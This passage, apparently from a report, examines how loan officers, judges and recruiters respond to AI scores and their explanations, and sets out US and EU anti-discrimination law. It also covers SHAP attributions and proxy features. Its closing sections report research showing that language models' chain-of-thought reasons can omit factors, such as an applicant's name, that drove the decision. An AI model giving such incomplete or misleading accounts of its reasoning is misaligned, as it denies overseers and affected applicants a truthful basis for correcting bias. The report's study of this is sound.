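If the bank applied its figures automatically, leaving out sex would remove the gap. When an officer decides, leaving out sex widens the gap from 2.8 points to 10, the same as with no AI. The officer also becomes less accurate, underestimating women by 4.6 points instead of 1. If the bank lent only to people with an estimate of at least 67, a typical woman would get a loan from an officer who saw separate averages for men and women, but not from one who saw the joint average. Gillis and colleagues worked with estimates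 and did not formally model yes-or-no decisions, but they expect the main conclusions to hold for those too.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The officer overestimates the gap.** An officer who believed that women and men were equally reliable would learn from the separate averages to rate women 1.8 points lower.
- **The officer is open to evidence.** If the standard deviation of the officer's belief were 2 instead of 10, the weight on the bank's figure would fall to about 0.26 and the gap would shrink only to 7.9 points.
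- **The bias is a mistaken belief.** An officer who simply dislikes lending to women won't start to like it after reading an average.
- **The records are accurate.** If they understate women's reliability, separate averages will teach the officer that error.
- **The officer understands the figure and updates rationally.** Someone who mistook a women's average for a joint one might mark women down a second time.

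Case-level disclosure could work in a similar way. An officer who assumed that being a woman lowers an applicant's log-odds by 1.0 could learn from "Sex (woman): −0.5" that the bank's records support only half of that. An officer who had assumed no difference could learn to expect one. Both would move towards the model's figure, which helps women only where officers are more biased against them than the model is.

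The model also shows a weakness in split designs that give the officer a score with the sex term neutralised. An officer who knows the applicant is a woman and thinks the score leaves out something important can mark her down for it. Hiding her sex from the officer would prevent this if the officer couldn't guess it.

Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 online participants to guess how well people had done in a maths test. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people, calculated either for men and women together or for each gender separately. Although women had done better than men overall, participants who saw the joint averages predicted higher scores for men. The predictions of those who saw separate averages did not clearly differ by gender.

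This fits the model only in part, and Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary. Participants with joint averages gave similar ratings to women and men of the same age and education. They seem to have misjudged how education related to test scores for each gender, but not to have assumed that a woman would do worse than a comparable man. The separate averages led participants to raise their estimates for women, which widened the gap between their ratings of women and men with similar profiles.

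### Judges who override differently by race

Kentucky judges setting bail already had access to a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state also began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to grant such release in borderline cases, on top of any effect of the prediction itself.

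Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for judges. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. Even so, the median Kentucky judge overrode the presumption of release for about two-thirds of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

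Judges also seem to have used the recommendation more readily for white defendants. In another draft of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants, although everyone in this group had the same recommendation.

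Differences in the scores explain only part of the overall disparity. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual difference was 9.3 points.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. It found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores appeared to influence judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score.

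The same discretion also protected young defendants. Virginia's tool counted youth as a risk, and full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual increase was 4 points, because judges were often lenient with them. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe such departures from the recommendations as systematic and suggest that judges were pursuing their own objectives. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so these judges may have been doing deliberately what supporters of disclosure want the loan officer to do for women.

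Neither study can show why judges treated Black and white defendants differently when their scores were the same. Judges see facts that a score leaves out, and some of those facts may differ by race. Whatever the reason, the difference arose from which recommendations judges chose to follow, so no explanation of a score could have revealed it.

### Mandatory display, recorded reasons and changed pay

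A bank could stop its officers from avoiding the explanation by showing the line about sex on the same screen as the score. Chan's results suggest that some officers would then approve applicants they would otherwise have refused, but that most would still follow the model. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals given the discriminatory AI could not avoid seeing that it favoured men, and they still ended up favouring men. Mandatory display would probably have the most effect on officers who object to the bias but would rather not know about it. It would have little effect on the decisions of those who agree with the model, and it might reassure them that they are right.

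Requiring officers to record their reasons would make them more accountable. But if they have to explain a decision only when they override the model, following a biased recommendation becomes the easier choice as well as the safer one. The bank could instead require a reason for either decision whenever neutralising the sex term would change the recommendation. For this applicant, the officer would then have to justify a refusal as carefully as an approval. The bank could also record whether officers opened the explanation, so that they would benefit less from not looking.

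EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article about the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would address the volunteers' complaint that they never learned how their decisions turned out. None of the experiments here tested whether recording reasons or giving personal feedback makes decisions fairer, and officers could learn to write acceptable reasons for decisions they had already made.

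Changing how officers are paid would address the motive for avoiding explanations. Suppose an officer earns $20 for each loan the borrower repays and loses $20 for each default. If the applicant's chance of repayment really is 43%, approving her costs the officer about $3 on average. If the sex term is a mistake and her chance is 55%, approving her earns the officer about $2. Paying for repayment therefore encourages officers to correct a bias that makes the model less accurate, if they recognise it, and discourages them from correcting one that is discriminatory but profitable.

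A fixed salary would remove that conflict, but it would also give officers less reason to assess risk carefully. The bank could instead keep the bonus but exclude from its calculation any loan the model would have recommended with the sex term neutralised. The officer would then lose nothing by approving this applicant, and the bank would bear the cost of any extra defaults. Even so, many of Chan's participants whose pay did not depend on repayment also skipped the explanation, since more than half of all participants skipped it and the two pay groups differed by about 10 points.

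## What a reviewer may lawfully do with the knowledge

Even a loan officer with no financial reason to follow a biased score needs a lawful way to depart from it. If the officer reads "Sex (woman): −0.5" beside a recommendation to refuse, and the bank has not yet told the applicant anything, the officer has four options.

| Response | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | Unlawful for the bank (settled) | Unlawful for the bank (settled) |
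| Add 0.5 to this woman's score because of her sex | Probably unlawful as a personal adjustment (argued) | No clear legal basis (argued) |
| Put the score aside and decide on the other facts | Lawful if men get the same treatment (settled) | Lawful on the same condition (settled) |
| Ask the bank to rescore everyone without sex | Lawful to ask, and the bank must stop using sex (settled); how far it may revise past results or proxies is disputed | Lawful to ask, and the bank must stop using sex (settled) |

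### Accepting the refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The bank's model subjects every woman it scores to *disparate treatment*, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also forbids lenders to consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The 2026 amendments did not change this rule, or the rule that age is the only protected attribute a credit scoring system may use as a variable (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

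The officer's good faith would not protect the bank, because disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", according to the official commentary that the Federal Reserve reproduces.

It would also be easy to show that sex made the difference. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court described the ordinary test of causation: change one fact and see whether the outcome changes. Changing this applicant's sex raises the figure from 43% to 55%, which turns the refusal into an approval.

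Employers face an even lower threshold. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids refusing to hire someone because of sex (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995), and a claimant can prove a violation by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" (U.S. Code, 2011). An employer that proves it would have rejected the candidate anyway avoids damages, but a court can still declare the practice unlawful and award legal costs. A −0.5 for sex in a hiring score could therefore help prove a violation even if it did not change the result.

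Accepting the refusal also creates a problem with the letter to the applicant. An American lender has 30 days to notify her, and must give its principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. One accepted way to pick the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The averages here are invented, except that half of the applicants are women.

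| Factor | Her contribution | Average contribution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sex | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Income | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loan size | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Sex ranks second, so an accurate letter would list "employment history" and "sex" as reasons, and the bank would be admitting in writing that it broke the law. If it left sex out, it would also break the notice rule. The bank can write an accurate and lawful letter only if it stops using sex in the decision.

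European law leads to the same answer. A 2004 directive forbids direct sex discrimination in access to goods and services, which include loans. It originally let member states exempt insurers, who could then charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from December 21, 2012, because it allowed unequal treatment to continue indefinitely. The exemption had never covered ordinary loans. The bank therefore could not defend the −0.5 by proving that women repay less often than men with the same finances, although the court in *Loomis* accepted a similar argument about accuracy in sentencing.

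In a Finnish case very similar to the running example, a man applied online for credit to buy building materials, and the lender refused him because of a score that took account of sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

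Routinely accepting scores also raises an issue under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank in the example scores applicants itself, but by the same reasoning, its decisions probably count as solely automated if its officers nearly always follow the model, even though the officers sign them.

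### Raising this woman's score

Adding 0.5 for a woman would bring the applicant to +0.2, the same total as a man with her finances. Supporters could say this is not a preference, since the officer only removes a penalty the bank should never have applied. That is arithmetically correct if every officer adds exactly 0.5 for every woman. A man whose income, loan and employment gap total −0.3 is still refused, and so is a woman with the same finances, whose total rises from −0.8 to −0.3.

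Adding back what the model deducts for being a woman corrects the score only if officers add exactly that amount. Suppose a woman's other terms sum to −0.2 and the model deducts 0.5 for her sex, giving her −0.7. An officer who adds 0.8 because the model seems unfair to women would approve her at +0.1, while a man with identical finances would still be refused at −0.2. He would have a straightforward claim of disparate treatment.

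Even an exact correction is legally risky in the United States. The officer would be applying the rule "add 0.5 if the applicant is a woman", and Regulation B states no exception for staff who consider sex in order to undo the model's use of it. The bank could reasonably argue that the two steps cancel out and that it has not, in the end, considered sex. But it's unclear whether a court would accept this argument from a bank that could have fixed the model instead.

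The law is more explicit about hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of sex or race. Congress was responding to public employment offices that had been reporting each candidate's test result as a rank within their own racial group. A recruiter who adds points to women's scores does something similar, though if the model had already subtracted points from women, that arguably broke the same rule. Courts would also have to decide whether an AI's score counts as an employment-related test.

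For-profit American lenders used to have one lawful way to favour a disadvantaged group, which was to set up a special purpose credit programme under a written plan and require participants to share a characteristic such as sex. Since July 21, 2026, they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* (2026). An officer's personal adjustment would never have qualified, because it has no written plan.

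EU law is more open to measures that favour a disadvantaged sex, but it leaves them to governments. The 2004 directive lets member states keep or adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. In employment, the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), then in *Marschall* (1997) accepted a preference that left room to consider each male candidate's circumstances. An officer who adds points privately has no national measure to rely on. The bank would have to argue that the adjustment removes direct discrimination, the same argument it would make in the United States.

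### Deciding afresh on the other facts

An officer who sets the score aside and looks only at income, loan size and employment history takes less legal risk. Neither legal system requires a lender to follow its own model, but men must get the same treatment. One of the commentary's examples of disparate treatment is a lender that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similar minority applicant, and the same logic applies to sex. If officers took a second look only at women's files, a man who had narrowly missed approval could complain.

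The bank could avoid this by using a trigger that does not depend on sex. If officers reopened every refused file with a total between −0.5 and 0, they would reconsider all the women whom the sex term alone had pushed below the threshold, as well as the men who had narrowly failed.

The officer must also judge the remaining facts without considering the applicant's sex. Regulation B forbids lenders to assume, or to infer from statistics, that a category of people is likely to have children and lose income as a result. The officer may ask about a gap in employment if the bank asks men the same question, but may not assume that a woman of 30 will probably take another career break, even if that seems sensible.

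If the officer still refuses the loan, the letter must give the actual reasons. When a person decides by judgement, the CFPB requires reasons that relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. When a score falls into a grey area and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment. The officer can therefore leave sex out of the letter only if the 43% played no part in the refusal, and the research on anchoring suggests that few people could be sure of that. It would be better for a colleague who has not seen the score to make the fresh decision.

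In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its duties for such stand-alone systems apply from December 2, 2027, after this year's postponement.

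No court has decided whether "interpret correctly" requires showing an overseer each protected attribute's contribution. Folding the sex term into the base would be hard to reconcile with the requirement, because the officer would misread the score. A system that removed sex from the model and fully explained the corrected score would probably comply, even if the explanation never mentioned sex. Article 14 therefore supports requiring truthful explanations more strongly than it supports disclosing protected attributes' contributions in each case.

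### Rescoring every applicant and *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An officer may ask the bank to rescore everyone, which deals with the cause. Lawyers disagree about how much the bank may then do, largely because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. White candidates passed far more often than others.

| Exam | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Hispanic pass rate | Lower parity ratio |
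|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 58% | 32% | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain | 64% | 38% | 38% | 0.59 |

No Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacancies then open. The city feared losing a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer could discard results for that reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Parity ratios below 0.8 were not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally good alternative with less effect on minorities.

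The bank's situation differs from New Haven's in two ways. The city's exams had not used race, and the city acted because of the racial pattern in the results. The bank's model does use sex, so removing it ends existing disparate treatment. The firefighters had also studied for months for an exam that the city then cancelled, whereas the bank can rescore applicants who are still waiting for an answer. The Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before giving it. Pauline Kim argued on similar grounds in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* doesn't stop employers from checking an algorithm for bias and changing it for future decisions. Her reading is persuasive, but the Supreme Court has not applied *Ricci* to an algorithm, and the case concerned employment rather than credit.

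The risk depends on which correction the bank chooses. If it scored everyone as a man, no man would lose an approval, but if it gave everyone the average sex term, it would refuse a man with the applicant's finances whom it would previously have approved. The bank could truthfully tell him that it now treats him exactly like a woman with the same finances. He would have a stronger complaint if the bank had already approved his loan and then withdrew it.

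The legal question is harder when the model no longer uses sex and the remaining gap between men and women comes from proxies. Suppose the bank drops the employment gap from the model because it lowers women's scores, not because it predicts badly. The bank would be choosing inputs by their effect on each sex, which is closer to what New Haven did. In its 2026 rule, the CFPB argued that fear of disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes between groups. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, in which he criticised disparate-impact rules for placing "a racial thumb on the scales". The agency declined lenders' request to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. An auditor who looks for proxies in an American consumer lender's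 model therefore has no assurance from the regulator that this is lawful, though the rule does not forbid it.

The EU has no equivalent of *Ricci*. Its law forbids *indirect discrimination*, a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A European bank that finds such an effect must justify the model's use of the employment gap or change it. In guidelines published after *Test-Achats*, the European Commission accepted that insurers could keep using real risk factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine. The bank could defend using the employment gap in the same way if it showed that the gap predicts default in its own right.

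### Why the amended Regulation B makes the line more important

For almost 50 years, Regulation B allowed disparate-impact claims under an "effects test", unless the challenged practice served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The amended regulation removes the test. The CFPB now reads the Act as covering a neutral criterion only if it is a proxy that the lender designed or applied intending to help or harm a protected group.

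| What the bank's records show | Federal claim on the CFPB's reading | Claim under a state disparate-impact law |
|---|---|---|
| "Sex (woman): −0.5" | Disparate treatment | Usually unnecessary |
| No sex term, and an employment-gap term that the bank chose in order to exclude women | Disparate treatment through an intentional proxy | Available |
| No sex term, and an employment-gap term that predicts default but lowers women's approval rate | None | Available unless the bank can justify the term |

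Evidence that a model relied directly on sex used to be one of several routes to a claim. On the CFPB's reading, a claimant without it now has to prove intent, which is difficult when developers have trained a model to find whatever predicts default. The log entry showing −0.5 would therefore be very valuable to an applicant's lawyer. The bureau wrote that merely asking about a protected characteristic is direct evidence that a lender may have considered it. An explanation that gives the attribute's exact effect on the score is much stronger evidence.

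This gives banks a good reason to remove protected attributes from their models, and a weaker reason to look for proxies afterwards. It may also tempt them to produce fewer explanations. They can't discard the explanations they use, since Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the information behind a consumer credit decision for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

The CFPB's reading may not last. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. The bureau acknowledged that two federal appeals courts had found that it does and two had assumed it, although the bureau considered their reasoning thin. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that fair housing groups and two companies sued in Washington on May 27 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written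 arguments will run until January 12, 2027. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on October 29. Meanwhile, lenders have to follow the amended regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Private claimants can still bring them in employment under Title VII, which expressly provides for them, and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and where the Supreme Court has recognised them. State fair lending laws may also impose disparate-impact liability (Cooley, 2026, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*), and for a personal loan these laws are now the main protection against unintended bias from proxies.

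How much they protect depends on the state:

- **Massachusetts.** In July 2025 the attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over claims that its AI underwriting had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.
- **New Jersey.** A broad disparate-impact rule took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association's lawyers called it the most expansive in the country, according to Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. The association sued in September 2026, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported.
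- **California.** Legislators passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement in lending and housing, according to Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

The association's argument repeats the dilemma from *Ricci*, since state law could impose liability for unequal outcomes and federal law could impose it for deliberately correcting them. National banks will probably keep testing for proxies because of these state laws. One commenter told the CFPB that, because of such laws, its rule was unlikely to change banks' compliance programmes.

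### Special-category data and the applicant's right to an explanation

In the EU, the attribute's legal status affects whether the bank may show it to the officer. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special-category data, which do not include sex or age, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care.

| Line in the explanation | Special-category data? |
|---|---|
| "Sex (woman): −0.5" | No |
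| "Age (28): −0.3" | No |
| "Disability: −0.5" | Yes, as health data |
| "Ethnic origin: −0.5" | Yes |
| "Postcode: −0.5", with a note that the postcode indicates ethnic origin | Arguably |

Data protection law limits the display of sex mainly through general principles, such as fairness and using no more data than necessary. Showing an officer the line for disability or ethnic origin would be a further use of data that the bank probably should not have in a credit model. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, also keeps special-category data out of creditworthiness assessments. The legal status of the postcode entry is uncertain because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 if they indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic. Disclosing a correlation, such as the link between colleges and women in Goyal and colleagues'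 experiment, could therefore be lawful for sex but restricted for ethnicity.

The applicant may be entitled to the information even if the officer never sees it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a bare formula would not be enough. The Court suggested explaining how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

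For the loan applicant, the most informative explanation of that kind would be that the model would have approved a man with her finances. This right applies to solely automated decisions, which since *SCHUFA* include some that a person signs. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an officer really did make. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, anyone significantly affected can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably begin to matter in practice in December 2027.

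A European bank that hid from its officers how its model used an applicant's sex could thus have to tell the applicant, who would then know more about the refusal than the officer who signed it.

### Where a protected attribute may lawfully count

American credit law lets a scoring model use age in ways that a human reviewer may not. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as the most favoured younger group. According to the commentary reproduced by the Federal Reserve, an officer who then exercises judgement may not consider age directly, and may use it only to interpret another relevant fact, such as a short employment record that makes sense for someone who has just left school.

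Suppose the reviewer's screen shows "Age (28): −0.3". The model may lawfully subtract the 0.3, but an officer who marks the applicant down again for being young breaks the law. An officer who adds the 0.3 back because youth seems an unfair reason to lower a score would also be considering age directly. The officer can lawfully do almost nothing with this information, which is the best legal argument for not showing reviewers an attribute the model is permitted to use.

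Employment law allows an employer to consider sex when it is a genuine requirement of the job, as when casting an actor. The exception is narrow, and under Title VII it never covers race.

The law gives doctors much more freedom to use protected attributes. The GDPR permits health data to be used for diagnosis and treatment under professional secrecy. The standard American equation for kidney function combines a blood test with the patient's age and sex, partly because women tend to have less muscle, which affects the test. A doctor who accepts that result is not discriminating, and other medical uses of protected attributes can be judged by whether they improve care for the patients concerned.

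The same equation once used race, and its correction shows how an institution can rescore people fairly. A 2009 version multiplied its estimate of kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients, making their kidneys look healthier. Patients could start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate fell to 20. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex had an estimate of 20.9 and did not. In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists recommended dropping race from the equation. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to correct their waiting times. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,000 had gained waiting time, an average of two years each.

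Only Black candidates received the correction, because the old formula had held back only them. The correction resembles adding 0.5 to women's scores in form, but the network set one rule for every hospital, and each patient's own test results determined the size of the correction. Those safeguards are missing when a loan officer alone adjusts women's scores.

### Whether knowledge creates liability

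The bank in the running example is liable before the officer reads anything, because the way it scored the applicant broke the law. The officer's knowledge can affect how much the bank pays. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an individual can recover her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and courts consider how far the violation was intentional when they set the punitive amount. A log showing that an officer opened the explanation, saw the sex term and refused the loan would be damaging evidence.

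Deliberately avoiding an explanation is a poor defence. The CFPB cites an appeals court's view that "reckless disregard" of the law can justify punitive damages, and treats it as a form of intentional conduct. In criminal and patent cases, the Supreme Court treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A loan officer who suspected bias and skipped the explanation, as many of Chan's participants did, could fit that description. It is untested whether a court would apply the doctrine to a loan officer. A claimant would seldom need it, since disparate treatment in lending does not depend on what the officer knew.

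Keeping the officer ignorant does not protect the organisation either. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor causes an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. The case involved a human supervisor's hostility to military service, so the analogy with a model is not exact. Still, a bank could hardly argue that its officer's ignorance excused the model's use of applicants' sex. The bank also needs to know the main reasons for a decision so that it can write an accurate refusal letter. Telling auditors but not officers is different, because someone with the power to correct the model then knows what it relied on.

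A lender may benefit more from not knowing about bias when it comes through a proxy. On the CFPB's reading, a claimant must show intent, and in constitutional cases the Supreme Court has required proof that officials acted "because of" a harmful effect and not merely "in spite of" it. A bank that learns its model's employment-gap term disadvantages women, but keeps the term because it predicts default, probably lacks that intent. But the finding could still help a claimant argue that the bank's stated reason was a pretext, so a cautious lawyer might advise the bank not to look. Regulation B offers some protection for self-tests that lenders follow with corrective action. The protection covers only tests that create information not already obtainable from loan files, so rescoring old applications would probably not qualify.

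European law penalises opacity more heavily. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer can be liable for sex discrimination without being at fault. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it added that an employer's refusal to give a rejected candidate any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. All three cases concerned employment, but the 2004 directive on goods and services also shifts the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. A European bank that had avoided examining its model would have no evidence to meet that burden.

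The officer's own liability is less clear. Regulation B defines a creditor as a person who regularly participates in credit decisions, which could literally include an employee, though claimants normally sue the lender. An officer who reports the sex term is better protected, because the Dodd-Frank Act forbids consumer finance companies to retaliate against employees who report, or refuse to take part in, what they reasonably believe is a violation of consumer financial law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An American officer could therefore decline to sign the refusal and ask for the model to be corrected, without deciding alone how many points the applicant deserves.

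## Whether the explanation reports the attribute truthfully

All three positions assume that the bank's system can produce the line "Sex (woman): −0.5" and disagree only about who should read it. The system in the running example can produce it because the model has a term for sex. It could not if the bank dropped sex and a proxy took over its role, or if the bank used a language model, which has no such terms and writes its reasons in prose.

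### A refusal with nothing protected in the explanation

Suppose the bank deletes the sex column, adds the college each applicant attended, and retrains the model. Women in the bank's records repaid less often than men with similar finances, so the new model subtracts 0.5 for attending a women's college, as this applicant did. A real model would probably spread the penalty over several features, including the employment gap.

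| Input | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Income | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Loan size | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Employment gap | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sex | −0.5 | Not an input |
| Women's college | Not an input | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **−0.3** | **−0.3** |

The model still puts the applicant's chance of repayment at 43%, and the bank still refuses the loan. Every line of the new explanation is accurate, and none names a protected attribute. A woman with the same finances who went to a mixed college would now get +0.2 and be approved, so the model penalises fewer women than before. An officer might also read the college line as a comment on the first applicant's education, as some of Goyal and colleagues' participants did.

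The bank could keep sex in the data and ask SHAP how much it contributed, even though the model doesn't use it. The answer depends on which version of SHAP the bank runs. SHAP has to estimate what the model would predict when it knows only some of an applicant's features, and there are two main ways to fill in the rest:

- **Interventional SHAP** fills in the unknown features from other applicants at random, ignoring correlations. It measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a different value.
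- **Conditional SHAP** fills them in from applicants who share the known features. It measures how much learning a feature changes the prediction that one should expect.

The two agree only when features are independent, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). To see how far they can differ, suppose half of the bank's applicants are women, one woman in five attended a women's college, and neither trait is related to the rest of an applicant's file.

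| Model | Version of SHAP | Sex | Women's college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (uses sex only) | Interventional | −0.25 | 0 |
| Original (uses sex only) | Conditional | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Retrained (uses college only) | Interventional | 0 | −0.45 |
| Retrained (uses college only) | Conditional | −0.025 | −0.425 |

In the second row, conditional SHAP gives the college half of the credit even though the original model ignores colleges. If SHAP reveals the applicant's sex first, the expected contribution falls from −0.25 to −0.5, and revealing her college then adds nothing. Revealing her college first causes the same fall, because everyone who attended a women's college is a woman, and revealing her sex then adds nothing. Averaging the two orders splits the −0.25 change equally between sex and college.

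In the retrained model, neither version of SHAP assigns anything close to a 0.5 penalty for being a woman. Interventional SHAP assigns sex a value of zero. Conditional SHAP assigns it −0.025, because learning that an applicant is a woman raises the chance that she attended a women's college only from 10% to 20%.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and uses credit risk as one of its examples. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model", since it credits only the features the model uses, and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". A bank that wants to know which inputs its model uses should probably choose interventional SHAP. A weakness of that method is that it tests the model on people who don't exist, such as men who attended women's colleges.

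Neither version of SHAP can identify which feature is the real source of a disadvantage. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, warns that the way SHAP divides credit between protected attributes and proxies can be technically correct and still mislead people about where discrimination comes from. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Switching from one version of SHAP to another does not help when two such features have nearly equal effects.

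Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that the organisation that runs a model can also deliberately build an explanation that conceals what the model relied on.

### Why a language model's reasons can omit the cause

If the bank gives the whole file to a language model, the bank can ask it for reasons along with the recommendation. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model generates this text, and everything in the file can influence it, including the applicant's name, so it may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

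The name can affect the decision without appearing in the reasons. The model still has the file when it produces its answer, so the name can influence the answer directly. The name can also influence which reasons the model writes. Debt payments of 40% of income could justify either a refusal or an approval, so a model that leans towards refusal because of the name can cite the debt. Training also tends to reward reasons that people find convincing, whether or not those reasons affected the decision.

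*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) separates two kinds of failure. An *incomplete* explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an *unsound* one cites a factor that did not influence it.

Turpin and colleagues drew attention to incomplete explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where they gave models questions from a benchmark of social stereotypes. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

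### Hiring decisions that changed with the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for the same problem in hiring. They gave language models real résumés from the IT sector, changed the names to signal each candidate's race and sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

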